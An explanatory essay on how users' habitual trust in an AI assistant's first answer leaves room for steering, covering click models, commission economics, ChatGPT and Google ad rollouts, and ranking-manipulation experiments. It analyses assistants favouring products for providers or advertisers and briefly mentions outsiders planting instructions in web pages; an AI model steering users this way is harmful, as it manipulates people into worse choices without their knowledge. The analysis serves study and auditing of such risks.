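# Habitual trust in an AI assistant's first answer and the room it leaves for steering users

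## From a list of links to a single answer

Many people now ask AI assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions they would once have typed into a search engine, such as which phone to buy or whether a claim is true. A search engine returns a page of links, while an assistant writes a reply. People who use an assistant every day may come to accept its first answer, meaning its initial reply or the first item in that reply, without checking it. Whoever controls that answer could favour a product, a source or an opinion, and the user might never find out.

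More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's post *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (21 October 2026). *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement in which product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations, which is still a lot of buying advice with so many users.

### What the user can still compare

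A search engine matches a query against an index of web pages, sorts the matches by estimated relevance and shows perhaps ten at a time, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The order influences people, but the alternatives stay on the screen, and anyone who doubts the top result can open others.

A recommender works without a query. It predicts from past behaviour what a person will click or buy, and fills a few slots on a video site's home page or in an online shop's row of suggested products with the items that score highest. The person can compare those items with one another but cannot see what the system passed over. Because the person never asked a question, there is no obvious standard for judging the selection wrong.

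An assistant may search the web, read the results and write a reply that picks products and merges sources, so the comparison is finished before the user reads anything. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a shopper who wants the phone with the best camera. Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, answers that the Oppo Find X9 Ultra is widely rated the best, while ChatGPT answers that its pick is the iPhone 17 Pro Max. Their September 2026 audit found that ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

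"Single answer" exaggerates a little, though. In the same audit, 71% of ChatGPT's product recommendations were grouped by category, and 82% included a question to help narrow the choice. So users often get alternatives and an invitation to continue. But unless they follow the links, the only descriptions of those options they read are the assistant's.

### Why people take what comes first

Position bias is the tendency to look at and choose an item because of its place in a list, whatever its quality. For example, a student clicks the first search result, but would have clicked a different one had Google put that one first. The student may just have been in a hurry and not read the others. But if they read five results and returned to the first because they believed Google must have put it there for a good reason, they showed trust bias, which is the part of position bias that comes from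 confidence in the system's ordering.

The default effect is the tendency to keep the option that applies if one does nothing. For example, a phone owner may still use the preinstalled browser after four years. The effect doesn't require a list of options or an opinion about their quality. With assistants, it can occur in two ways. Users may keep the assistant that came with their device, and when an assistant books or buys something for them, they may accept whichever option goes through unless they object.

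Automation bias means following an automated system's advice, or failing to act because it gave none, instead of checking for oneself. The standard example is a driver who follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. The failure to act is easier to miss, as when a writer sends a letter with the wrong surname in it because the spellchecker underlined nothing.

All four terms describe reasons people accept what they are offered. Overreliance is a bad outcome in which someone accepts a system's output when it is wrong or worse than what they could have found themselves. A cook who undercooks chicken because an assistant gave too low a temperature has overrelied. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, define overreliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust, and name automation bias as one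 possible cause. The distinction is useful because people also accept answers they half doubt, to save time. A person can also show position bias without overrelying if the top item is the best one.

Their definition centres on wrong outputs. For recommendations, the words "worse than what the user could have found" matter most, because a poor hotel recommendation is seldom false, but the hotel may cost more than the one down the road or be further from the beach. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance becomes harder to detect where there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer, and much everyday advice has no such benchmark.

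### What counts as steering

Steering means shaping an answer so that users choose what serves someone else, when a neutral answer would have led them to choose differently. It can work through placement, which changes only the order of the options and describes them neutrally, or through persuasion, which uses wording such as praise for one option or doubts about the others. If 30 out of 100 people would buy a certain kettle after a neutral reply, and 50 buy it after a reply that puts it first, the steering changed 20 people's choices. The other 30 would have bought the kettle anyway, so counting them would inflate the effect.

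Several things look like steering but are not. An honest error, such as an out-of-date price, does not consistently favour anyone. Errors that repeatedly favour one company do count as steering, even if nobody planned them, because the definition depends on whom the answer serves, not on intent. Readers can discount a labelled advertisement because they know somebody paid for it. Personalisation that the user wants, such as leaving steakhouses out of a vegetarian's dinner suggestions, serves the user. But an assistant that also remembered that this user rarely objects to high prices, and used that to suggest more expensive hotels, would be steering. A rough test is whether the user would be content to hear the reason for the choice.

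Even a labeled ad can leave readers unsure which part the sponsor paid for. Google has been testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, that include an "independent AI explainer" about the product, written by its Gemini model. The "Sponsored" label applies to the whole ad, including the explainer.

The provider, the company that trains and runs the assistant, has the most ways to steer users. It chooses the training data, writes the standing instructions that users do not see, and decides which sources the assistant can draw on. Those decisions can have a commercial side even when no advertiser is involved. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer gives ChatGPT access to Politico and Business Insider. A business that deploys another company's model,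 such as a travel agency with a chat window on its site, can add its own instructions. An advertiser normally has to go through the provider or the deploying business.

Outsiders can, without anyone's permission, write web pages in a form that assistants tend to pick up and repeat, or plant instructions for the model in a page. Finally, training can tilt a model without anyone intending it, for instance because one brand fills far more of the training text than its rivals do. *Claude is a space to think*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, gives this kind of uncertainty as a reason for caution about ads. It argues that developers' understanding of how models turn the goals set for them into specific behaviour is still developing, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable results.

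### Advertising arrives

Google began rolling out ads in AI Overviews in October 2024, according to Search Engine Journal. Ads have since reached AI Mode, and on 29 October Sood (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* that Google was extending them to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Google said in January 2026 that it had no plans for ads in the separate Gemini app, but later that year said it was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*.

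OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. Labelled ads would appear below the answer for adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription at $8 a month in the US. Of the post's five principles, the most relevant here is "answer independence": "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalisation, keep offering a way to avoid ads, and not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

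OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records that the US test began on 9 February. By 11 August, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A week later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced an expansion to 31 European countries, where ads started by the end of the month. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ad revenue running at $1 billion a year. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

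All four posts up to the end of August repeat that ads do not influence answers. That promise does not cover how conversations influence ads. According to OpenAI's page on the test, the company picks ads by the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads. Tom's Guide told readers in *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) that conversations would not be used to target ads, which OpenAI's description contradicts.

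OpenAI has changed other parts of its advertising programme. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the rules had changed four times since March. Allowing these ads changed what companies may advertise, which is separate from the January commitment to keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health or politics. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) had predicted something similar the day after launch. Battelle found the first ads harmless enough, compared them with Google's beginnings 25 years earlier, and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and buying models later.

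The promise about answers has some engineering behind it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes an ad system that turns the conversation into search queries, looks up possible matches and has a language model nominate candidates, all apart from the system that writes the reply. This separation makes an advertiser's bid less likely to change a sentence as ChatGPT writes it, but advertising could still influence answers more slowly, through what the company rewards when it trains the next model. OpenAI has a financial incentive to allow this, since most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, and it stands to earn more when a conversation leaves the user ready to buy.

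In March, OpenAI also reported that its own measurements showed no impact on consumer trust. This is weak evidence that answers aren't being steered, because users who hadn't noticed any steering would go on trusting the assistant. The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries* notes that the company's privacy claims are stated principles rather than audited facts. The promise of independent answers in OpenAI's posts is also unaudited, though none of this shows that it is false.

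Anthropic took the opposite position on 4 February (date from MacRumors, *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free*, 2026). It said Claude would carry no sponsored links and no advertiser would influence its replies. Anthropic's example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. People expect some paid entries in search results and filter them, but in a written reply they may be unable to tell which recommendation has a commercial motive. Anthropic objects even to ads outside the reply, because they reward keeping people in the conversation, and it argues that such incentives tend to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

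The company then made the point far more crudely in four Super Bowl commercials. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how a helpful adviser, standing in for a chatbot, breaks off to pitch an unrelated product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials "clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important principle for ads forbade exactly this, and that users would reject it. He added that ads pay for access for billions of people who cannot afford a subscription.

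Altman has a case about the commercials, since they showed a practice that OpenAI had ruled out in writing three weeks earlier. But his reply does not address the argument in Anthropic's post, which is about where incentives lead over several years. Both companies are also defending the way they make money, which for Anthropic is subscriptions and business contracts. Anthropic concedes that its choice to keep Claude ad-free has tradeoffs, and promises only to explain itself if it changes course. Outsiders who write pages for assistants to find could still influence an ad-free Claude.

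### The argument in four premises

The concern about habitual trust does not require that any company is steering today. It rests on four premises:

1. Users take the first answer.
2. Repeated good answers reduce checking.
3. Those who control the answer can tilt it, and sometimes would.
4. Users do not notice.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Ibrahim and colleagues list the stakes among the factors that affect reliance, so people might accept the first answer about batteries but shop around for a mortgage. If so, steering would be common in small purchases and rare in those that could ruin someone financially.

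People might rarely check an assistant's answers even on the first day, in which case habit doesn't put long-time users in more danger than new ones. Or experience might teach people where an assistant goes wrong, though Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to apply what they had learned about a model's successes and failures in one domain to another. For example, someone who has gotten good recipes from an assistant for a year may still misjudge its advice on insurance.

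The premise about tilting combines two claims, that an assistant's answers can be tilted and that someone would tilt them. Experiments in which an assistant steers on purpose provide evidence about the first. Willingness is harder to study, because a company able to tilt its answers may still decide that the risk to its reputation is too great. Altman makes this kind of argument when he says users would reject such ads, but it holds only if users notice the tilt. They would surely notice a sales pitch in the middle of a workout plan, but it is much less clear that they would notice if two hotels swapped places in a recommendation.

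A single user can't easily notice steering, because they see only one reply and have nothing to compare it with. Auditors can collect many replies and look for drift, a change over time that moves an assistant's recommendations away from the user's interest. An outside audit uses only what the public can see, so auditors send queries themselves or collect the replies that volunteers received. An inside audit needs access to the provider's logs, instructions or model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's behaviour), or the power to run experiments on live traffic. It therefore requires the provider's cooperation or a law that compels it.

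## What theory predicts about clicking, checking and biased advice

Search companies train their ranking systems on clicks, so their engineers need to know how many of an item's clicks are due to its quality and how many to its place on the page. The formulas they use for this can, at least in principle, separate position bias from trust bias. Economists have instead studied how commissions bias an adviser's recommendations and what keeps the adviser honest.

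### Looking and trusting

The standard formula, the position-based model, multiplies two probabilities:

chance of a click = chance of looking at rank k × chance that the item is relevant

Under the examination hypothesis, an item's rank affects only whether people look at it, and anyone who looks correctly judges whether it is relevant, meaning what they wanted. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (Gollapudi and Panigrahy, 2010) traces the idea to eye-tracking studies in which people were less likely to look at lower results. If the hypothesis holds, a bad hotel listed first would get plenty of attention but no extra bookings from people it doesn't suit.

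Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, dropped the assumption of correct judgement. Write θ for the chance of looking at a given rank and γ for the chance that the item is relevant. Someone who looks at a relevant item clicks it with probability ε⁺, and someone who looks at an irrelevant item clicks it anyway with probability ε⁻. Both can differ from rank to rank:

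chance of a click = θ × [ε⁺ × γ + ε⁻ × (1 − γ)]

Trust bias appears in this formula as a higher ε⁻ near the top of the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel would suit 20% of the people searching. At rank 1, 90% of searchers look at it, and 40% of those it doesn't suit click anyway once they look. At rank 5, 50% look, and only 10% of those it doesn't suit click once they look. People it does suit click 98% of the time once they look, at either rank. The hotel then gets clicks from 46% of searchers at rank 1 and 14% at rank 5, while the position-based model would predict 18% and 10%. Even a hotel that suited nobody would get clicks from 36% of searchers at rank 1, which makes the top position valuable to someone who wants to steer users.

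Agarwal and colleagues fitted both formulas to searches in Gmail and Google Drive from two weeks in May 2018, with five or six results per query. The formula that included trust fitted new data 3% to 5% better by log-likelihood. People who looked at a relevant item nearly always clicked it, whatever its rank. Trust mostly affected irrelevant items, which got far more clicks near the top. In a live test with about 100 million queries per version, correcting for trust raised the click-through rate by 0.33% over a ranking that corrected only for whether people looked at an item. But people searching their own email usually know what they are looking for and notice a wrong click within seconds. Someone asking which travel insurance to buy may not discover a bad choice for years, so trust could matter more there.

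Ignoring trust can also make a ranking system repeat its own mistakes, because it could keep an item at the top for clicks the item got by being there. The usual correction divides an item's click rate by the chance that people looked at it. For the invented hotel, that gives 46% ÷ 90%, or an apparent relevance of about 51%, when the true figure is 20%. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes an "affine" correction, which first subtracts the clicks that even an irrelevant item would get at that rank and then rescales the rest. For the hotel, this brings the estimate back to 20%.

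People may also take the first item without trusting the system at all. In the cascade model, which Gollapudi and Panigrahy describe, a person reads from the top and stops at the first item that is good enough. If the first kettle would satisfy half of readers and the second would satisfy 60%, the second gets only 30% of the clicks, but it would get 60% if it were listed first. This model may better describe how people read an assistant's reply, where each option takes a paragraph rather than a line.

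### What data could tell them apart

Under the position-based model, a search engine can measure how often people look at each rank by shuffling its results. Every rank then holds items of the same average quality, so any difference in clicks between ranks must come from how often people look. With trust bias, the difference also depends on how much people trust each rank, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that shuffled results alone cannot separate the two effects. They used an algorithm that repeatedly estimates, for each logged result, how likely it is that the person looked and that the item was relevant, then uses those estimates to update the probabilities in the formula.

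Doubling the chance of looking at a rank and halving both ε⁺ and ε⁻ there gives exactly the same click rates, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart from clicks alone. Clicks combined with independent ratings of relevance can show how much more often people click good items than bad ones at each rank, but not how many people looked. Eye-tracking can measure that. If people look at two equally relevant results and still click the higher one more often, trust is the likely reason. Agarwal and colleagues based their formula on a study that found this pattern. Experiments that reorder lists measure the total effect of position.

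Researchers also need to see the same items at different ranks. Gollapudi and Panigrahy show that relevance and position can be separated only if chains of shared items link the ranks. If one group of results appears only at ranks 1 and 2 and another only at ranks 3 and 4, researchers can't compare the groups without a further assumption. Shuffling results can provide these links, but a company that runs several ranking systems already has logs in which the same item appears in different places. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, offer a method that avoids disruptive experiments.

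If an assistant always names the same phone first and offers no alternatives, its provider could learn from the logs that most users buy that phone, but not whether they would have bought a different one had the assistant named it. The provider could find out by varying the first answer at random among several reasonable options. The Chinese search company Baidu has done something close to this. *Approximated Doubly Robust Search Relevance Estimation* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2022) describes showing randomly chosen results in the top slot to collect cleaner data on relevance. This makes the results comparable with each other, but the clicks still reflect any trust people place in the top slot.

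The results would also depend on the question. Gollapudi and Panigrahy found that clicks fall off differently for people looking for a particular site, such as CNN's, than for people researching a subject like voice recognition. A single figure for "trust in the first answer" would average over very different situations.

### When checking stops being worth it

Click models describe single visits, but habitual trust builds up over many. The model in this part is a simple illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the research literature.

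A user doesn't know how often an assistant gives bad answers. Before the first answer they consider every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n good answers and no bad one, they should expect the next to be bad with probability 1/(n + 2). A bad answer costs them L. Checking costs c in time and effort and always catches a bad answer. So they check only if

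L / (n + 2) > c

If a bad answer costs $20 and a check costs $0.50, the user checks the first 38 answers. If all 38 are good, the expected loss from the next one is $20 ÷ 40, or $0.50, which equals the cost of a check, so they stop checking. If a bad answer costs $2 instead, they stop after two good ones. If it costs $2,000 and a proper check takes $20 worth of effort, they stop after 98. In the first example, a user who already knows of a friend's eight good answers needs 30 of their own.

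Once users stop checking, they learn nothing more about bad answers that only a check would reveal. They keep believing that 1 answer in 40 is bad, whatever the assistant does. A more far-sighted user would keep making occasional checks because each check also helps them predict the quality of future answers. Checking one answer in 50 at random would cost an average of one cent per answer. Studies of repeated use address whether real users check less over time.

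Suppose the assistant starts recommending, in a share q of choices, a product that costs $2 more than an equally good one. A user who knows q expects to lose $2 × q per choice by not checking. Checking costs $0.50 per choice, so they check only if q is above 25%. At 20%, users lose an average of $0.40 per choice, or $400,000 per million choices. Checking every choice would cost them $500,000, so even a fully informed user would tolerate the loss from steering.

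Above 25%, a fully informed user would start checking, but one who still relies on the first 38 answers would not. The extra cost comes from out-of-date beliefs:

| Share of choices overcharged | Loss per million choices if nobody checks | Part a fully informed user would bear anyway | Part due to out-of-date beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
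| 40% | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| 60% | $1,200,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 |

In the last two rows, the $500,000 is the cost of the checks an informed user would make. Warning users about steering could remove only the losses in the last column. Reducing a tolerated loss requires making checking cheaper or getting the assistant to stop overcharging. A company that knew its users' checking costs could take up to $0.50 per choice from them without giving even the best-informed users a reason to check.

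An auditor acting on behalf of everyone could check a random sample of 1,000 choices for $500 and, at q = 20%, would find about 200 overcharges. So an audit can be well worth its cost even when no individual user has a reason to check.

### How commissions bend advice

Whether anyone would tilt the answers depends on what they gain from it. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who cannot tell which is more suitable. The two sellers pay the adviser commissions, f_A and f_B, only when their own product sells. The adviser also gains an amount w if the customer ends up with the more suitable product, because of possible fines, reputation or professional conscience. The adviser recommends A whenever the chance that A is more suitable is at least

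1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / (2w)

If the commissions are equal, the threshold is 50% and the customer gets the product that is more likely to fit, even if each seller pays thousands. If w is $100 and A pays $40 more than B, the threshold falls to 30%, so the adviser recommends A even when B has almost a 70% chance of being the better fit. Only the difference between the commissions biases the advice, and the bias grows when the adviser cares less about suitability.

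Competition between sellers can therefore keep advice honest. When both have the same production costs, they have equal reason to pay commissions, which cancel out however little the adviser cares. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay more and gains market share. Some of that shift is efficient, since the product is cheaper to make, but with secret commissions and a low w, the shift is larger than is efficient.

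Disclosure reduces commissions in this model, because customers who see a larger commission trust the recommendation less and will pay less for the product. But it reduces the lower-cost seller's commission more. When the adviser cares a lot about suitability, this makes the outcome less efficient, because the lower-cost seller was already selling too little.

Real markets only partly fit the theory. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied two policy changes that narrowed the gap between commissions on different retirement products. Some of the changes in demand were consistent with biased advice, but others were less intuitive.

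Customers can also protect themselves if they expect bias. *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) compares "wary" customers, who understand the adviser's incentives, with "naive" ones, who assume advice is impartial. Because naive customers underestimate how often the adviser will recommend the premium product, the seller profits most by giving them free advice and raising both the product's price and the commission. An adviser who cares little enough about suitability recommends the premium product to everyone without finding out what suits each customer.

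Wary customers anticipate all this, so sellers cannot exploit them in the same way. They still get somewhat biased advice, because a moderate commission also gives the adviser a reason to learn what they need. Banning commissions protects naive customers but can leave wary ones with less well-informed advice. A general warning may be enough to make naive customers wary, so sellers have a reason not to issue one.

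The model predicts free advice for naive customers, but a free assistant's users aren't necessarily naive, since companies also give products away to attract users. If OpenAI keeps its promise of independent answers, the ads in ChatGPT are not commissions in the model's sense, even when advertisers pay per purchase.

### When the adviser owns a seller

A provider with its own products to promote may have a reason to steer users even without commissions. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies an intermediary that owns one of two competing sellers. Some buyers compare the products themselves, and the rest rely on the intermediary, which sends some of them to its own seller when the rival would suit them better.

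The intermediary first steers the buyers who are closest to indifferent, and they lose almost nothing. Each further group it steers loses more. If prices and quality stay fixed, the total loss from poor matches grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the bias quadruples the loss. A small bias therefore does users little harm and is hard for them to notice.

Sellers do, however, adjust their prices and quality in response to biased advice. When they compete mainly on price, the favoured seller can charge more because it has guaranteed customers, and bias always hurts consumers. De Cornière and Taylor call this case conflict and give price comparison sites as an example. When sellers compete mainly on quality, as free services funded by advertising often do, a larger audience gives the favoured seller more reason to invest, and bias can leave consumers better off. Their term for this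 case is congruence, and their example is online maps. By the same reasoning, shopping advice from an assistant would mostly fall under conflict. Its choice of news sources might fall under congruence, though the model includes only what readers enjoy and omits the harm of a slanted opinion.

If users are unaware of bias, the intermediary in the model makes its answers as biased as it can. Telling users how large the bias is reduces the bias under conflict but doesn't eliminate it. Under congruence, telling them may change nothing, because the favoured product is better and users have good reason to follow the advice.

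Forcing the intermediary to send half of its users to each seller also backfires. Everyone gets the right match, but sellers guaranteed half of those users compete less and offer worse deals. In 2016 the High Court in London rejected a similar remedy, random selection of the map provider in Google's results.

### If users never see the better answer

Reputation restrains an adviser much less when users cannot see the answer they would otherwise have received. In the version of their model where reputation does restrain the adviser, Inderst and Ottaviani assume that everyone learns afterwards whether the product was suitable, and that the adviser loses all future business after an unsuitable sale. A hotel guest knows whether the room was clean, but not that an assistant passed over an equally good hotel that cost $20 less.

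Suppose only one poor recommendation in ten is discovered, and reputation is the adviser's only reason to avoid them. Then w falls from $100 to $10, and a commission gap of $4 biases the advice as much as a gap of $40 did before. With a gap of $10, the adviser always recommends A. Reputation would still deter an assistant's provider from sending people to a filthy hotel, but it would do much less to prevent recommendations that are acceptable but slightly worse than the best.

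Competition between sellers works better, because equal commissions cancel out even if users notice nothing. But it requires that the sellers can pay similar amounts and that the assistant's provider doesn't own one of them. Competition between assistants is less reliable, because asking a second one takes extra time, like any other check. If the two recommend different phones, the user still doesn't know whether either answer is biased.

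The model assumes that wary users know roughly how strong the provider's incentives are, so they can allow for bias without seeing commissions or better answers. Real users may guess wrong, and if they never see the better answer, they can't correct the guess from experience. De Cornière and Taylor point out that even when users guess correctly, fully rational ones will keep following the advice if only a few queries are biased and they don't know which. These users also tolerate a loss, but not because their beliefs are mistaken.

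Disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation does not matter, according to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, an article about the research on commissions. But disclosure helps only if people discount the advice by the right amount. Inderst and Ottaviani cite evidence that many people follow advice too closely even when they know the adviser's incentives. In one experiment, people guessed the number of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could inspect it closely. Their guesses were 28% higher when the adviser earned more for high guesses than when the adviser earned more for accurate ones.

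## Experiments that reorder ranked lists

Researchers test how much an item's position in a list affects clicks by reordering the items and checking whether people still click the same items or the same positions.

### Swapping Google's results

Thorsten Joachims, Laura Granka, Bing Pan and colleagues ran some of the best-known experiments on reordered search results between 2005 and 2007. In one, volunteers looked up specific information on Google. Some saw the results in Google's order, and others saw the top two swapped. Expert judges later rated each result's relevance. Radlinski and Joachims (2006) report some of the counts in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. When Google's order put the better result first, volunteers clicked it in 20 of 36 cases and the second result in 2. When a swap put the better result second, they still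 clicked the top result more often, in 12 of 36 cases compared with 9 for the second.

The worse result of a pair got clicks in about 6% of cases when it came second and 33% when it came first. Quality mattered too, because second place got 9 clicks when it held the better result and only 2 when it held the worse one. The numbers are small, and the worse result's lead of 12 clicks to 9 when it came first could be chance. But Radlinski and Joachims saw something similar in a search engine they had built for a large archive of academic papers. Users clicked the fifth result in about 5% of searches, and they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when it was moved to first or second place.

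Granka's eye-tracking studies suggest one reason people click the first result even when the second is better. People usually read from the top, and they were less likely to look at the result just below the one they clicked than at the one just above it. Someone who clicked the first result may never have looked at the second. Pan and colleagues' 2007 paper *In Google We Trust* found that people favoured high-ranked results even when independent judges had rated those results the least relevant in the list.

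Other researchers reversed the whole list, and *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues, 2018) compares two such experiments. In a 2007 study by Joachims and colleagues, the top place still got 15% of clicks after the reversal, while the bottom place got 5%, up from 2% in the normal order. In a 2008 study by Keane and colleagues, the top place got 40% and the bottom place 10%, up from 0%. A few people evidently read to the end and found the good result there.

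### Shuffled recommendations in a digital library

Collins and colleagues tested the same thing on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For five months in 2017, they recommended related articles to users of Sowiport, a digital library, and JabRef, a program for managing references. They delivered about 10 million recommendations in lists of six and shuffled roughly half of the lists at random.

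If order had made no difference, every position in Sowiport's shuffled lists would have had a click rate of 0.123%. The top position had 0.189%, 53% higher. In JabRef, the top position got 87% more clicks than expected. Readers could still tell good recommendations from bad ones, though. On Sowiport, the article the system considered most relevant drew on average 29% more clicks than other articles in the same position. Articles picked at random from the whole collection got about a tenth as many clicks as the system's normal picks.

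This suggests that placement works best among reasonable options. A provider could use it to move people from one decent hotel to another, but would find it much harder to send them to a terrible one. De Cornière and Taylor predict something similar with their model, in which the intermediary starts with the buyers who are closest to indifferent. Collins and colleagues also suggest that the six articles may have been so alike that readers lost little by taking the top one.

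Two smaller studies of recommenders that they cite found much less position bias, and one of them, by Zheng and colleagues, found none. In the other, by Teppan and Zanker, how much people wanted an item mattered more than its position, specifically when the researchers encouraged them to examine the list closely. People asked to read a list carefully may behave differently from people glancing at a sidebar. On Sowiport, hardly anyone clicked a recommendation, so the experiment shows more about what people notice than about what advice they accept.

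### Does a higher place earn more trust?

Clicks alone don't show what people think of a result. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) reports three experiments that also measured trust. The 3,196 participants, all in the United States, each saw a page of ten results for a question about Covid-19, with the accurate results in random order, and clicked the one they would use to answer it. The researchers then highlighted one to three results and asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that each was trustworthy.

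Each step down the page cut the odds of a click by about 16%, so the odds at the tenth place were roughly a fifth of those at the first. But people did not rate higher-ranked results as more trustworthy. This held whether or not they had clicked the result, for familiar and unfamiliar websites, and for questions on which medical sources disagreed. The scale could detect differences in trust, since people rated false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones and rated accurate results 0.69 points higher if they had clicked them.

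These results count against the idea that people find a page more credible because it comes first. They don't rule out trust bias, because someone may consider ten medical websites equally honest and still assume that the first one answers the question best. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point out that other researchers had confused these two kinds of trust when citing *In Google We Trust*. Its title refers to trust in Google's ranking, which affected how relevant the results seemed. Pan and colleagues didn't measure whether people found the information more credible. To test for trust bias, researchers would need to ask people, before they open any results, which one they expect to be most useful.

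The false results were among the top three, but only 2.6% of the people who saw one clicked it. That is reassuring about blatant falsehoods such as "Covid is a hoax", but someone who rejects those could easily miss that the second insurance policy on a list is a slightly better deal than the first.

### Hotels in random order

Clicking a search result takes almost no effort, so it would be more worrying if a result's position also affected what people buy. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016; published in *Marketing Science* in 2018) studied this using data on 166,036 hotel searches on the travel site Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. In about a third of these searches, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order.

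Under the random order, people clicked on hotels in the first five positions about 6 percentage points more often than on similar hotels below the twentieth. But once they had opened a hotel's page, they were as likely to book it whether it was at the top of the list or near the bottom.

Under Expedia's normal order, people were also more likely to book after clicking a hotel near the top, probably because Expedia puts better hotels higher. Without the random lists, a researcher might have concluded that a high position made people more likely to book. Ursu estimates that one place on the list is worth $2.64 on average, for hotels that charged about $160 a night. Earlier estimates without randomised lists were as high as $35.

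A high position in the list is still valuable to a hotel, because twice as many clicks bring twice as many bookings if the same share of visitors book. But the travellers in this study checked the hotel's page before they paid. It showed them more photos and previous guests' reviews, and they seem to have judged the hotel on those.

Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia reserved certain slots, including the fifth, for ads offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. When such an ad appeared, the fifth-ranked hotel moved down to sixth place on the screen, and people clicked it less often. Ursu concludes that people click higher hotels more because reaching them takes less effort, not because they expect them to be better. The test shows that effort matters, but it is weaker evidence that expectations don't, because an ad may draw attention away from the hotel beneath it, and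 people might expect less of the sixth item on a page without counting how many of the items above it are hotels.

The data have two other limits. Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it included a disproportionate number that ended in a booking. Also, people chose which hotels to click, even though Expedia randomised the order. Those who scroll down to the twentieth hotel may be keener to book than those who click the first. If so, a high position could make people somewhat more likely to book after a click, but the difference between the two groups would hide that effect.

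In Ursu's simulations, sorting hotels by their estimated value to travellers nearly doubled the benefit to consumers and raised revenue by as much as 4.59%. Compiani (2023) describes a conflict between benefiting consumers and raising revenue, since a platform that wants to maximise immediate revenue should favour products with high margins. Even so, the paper's proposed ranking did better than Expedia's on both.

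### The search engine manipulation effect

The most famous reordering experiments are about elections. Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported five of them, with 4,556 participants, in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections*. Epstein (2023) attached the paper to testimony before the US Senate Judiciary Committee.

The first four experiments used a contest that Americans knew little about, the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine. It gave everyone the same 30 real web pages, six to a screen, but in different orders. One group saw them sorted from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse, and a third saw an order that favoured neither. Participants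 then chose a candidate again.

In some experiments, Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias by placing one page that favoured the other candidate third or fourth on the first screen. The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election, with three candidates and real voters who had not yet voted.

Their main measure is the percentage increase in votes for whichever candidate the ranking favoured:

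increase = (votes after the search − votes before) ÷ votes before

In the first experiment, 68 people saw a biased order. The favoured candidates had 31 of their votes before the search and 46 after. The published increase of 48.4% is the net gain of 15 votes as a share of the 31 initial supporters. As a share of all 68 people, the gain is 22%. The table gives both figures, with the net gains calculated from the published vote counts.

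| Experiment | People who saw a biased order | Published increase | Net gain as a share of those people | Showed no awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 48.4% | 22% | 75% |
| San Diego, fourth result disguised | 68 | 63.3% | 28% | 85% |
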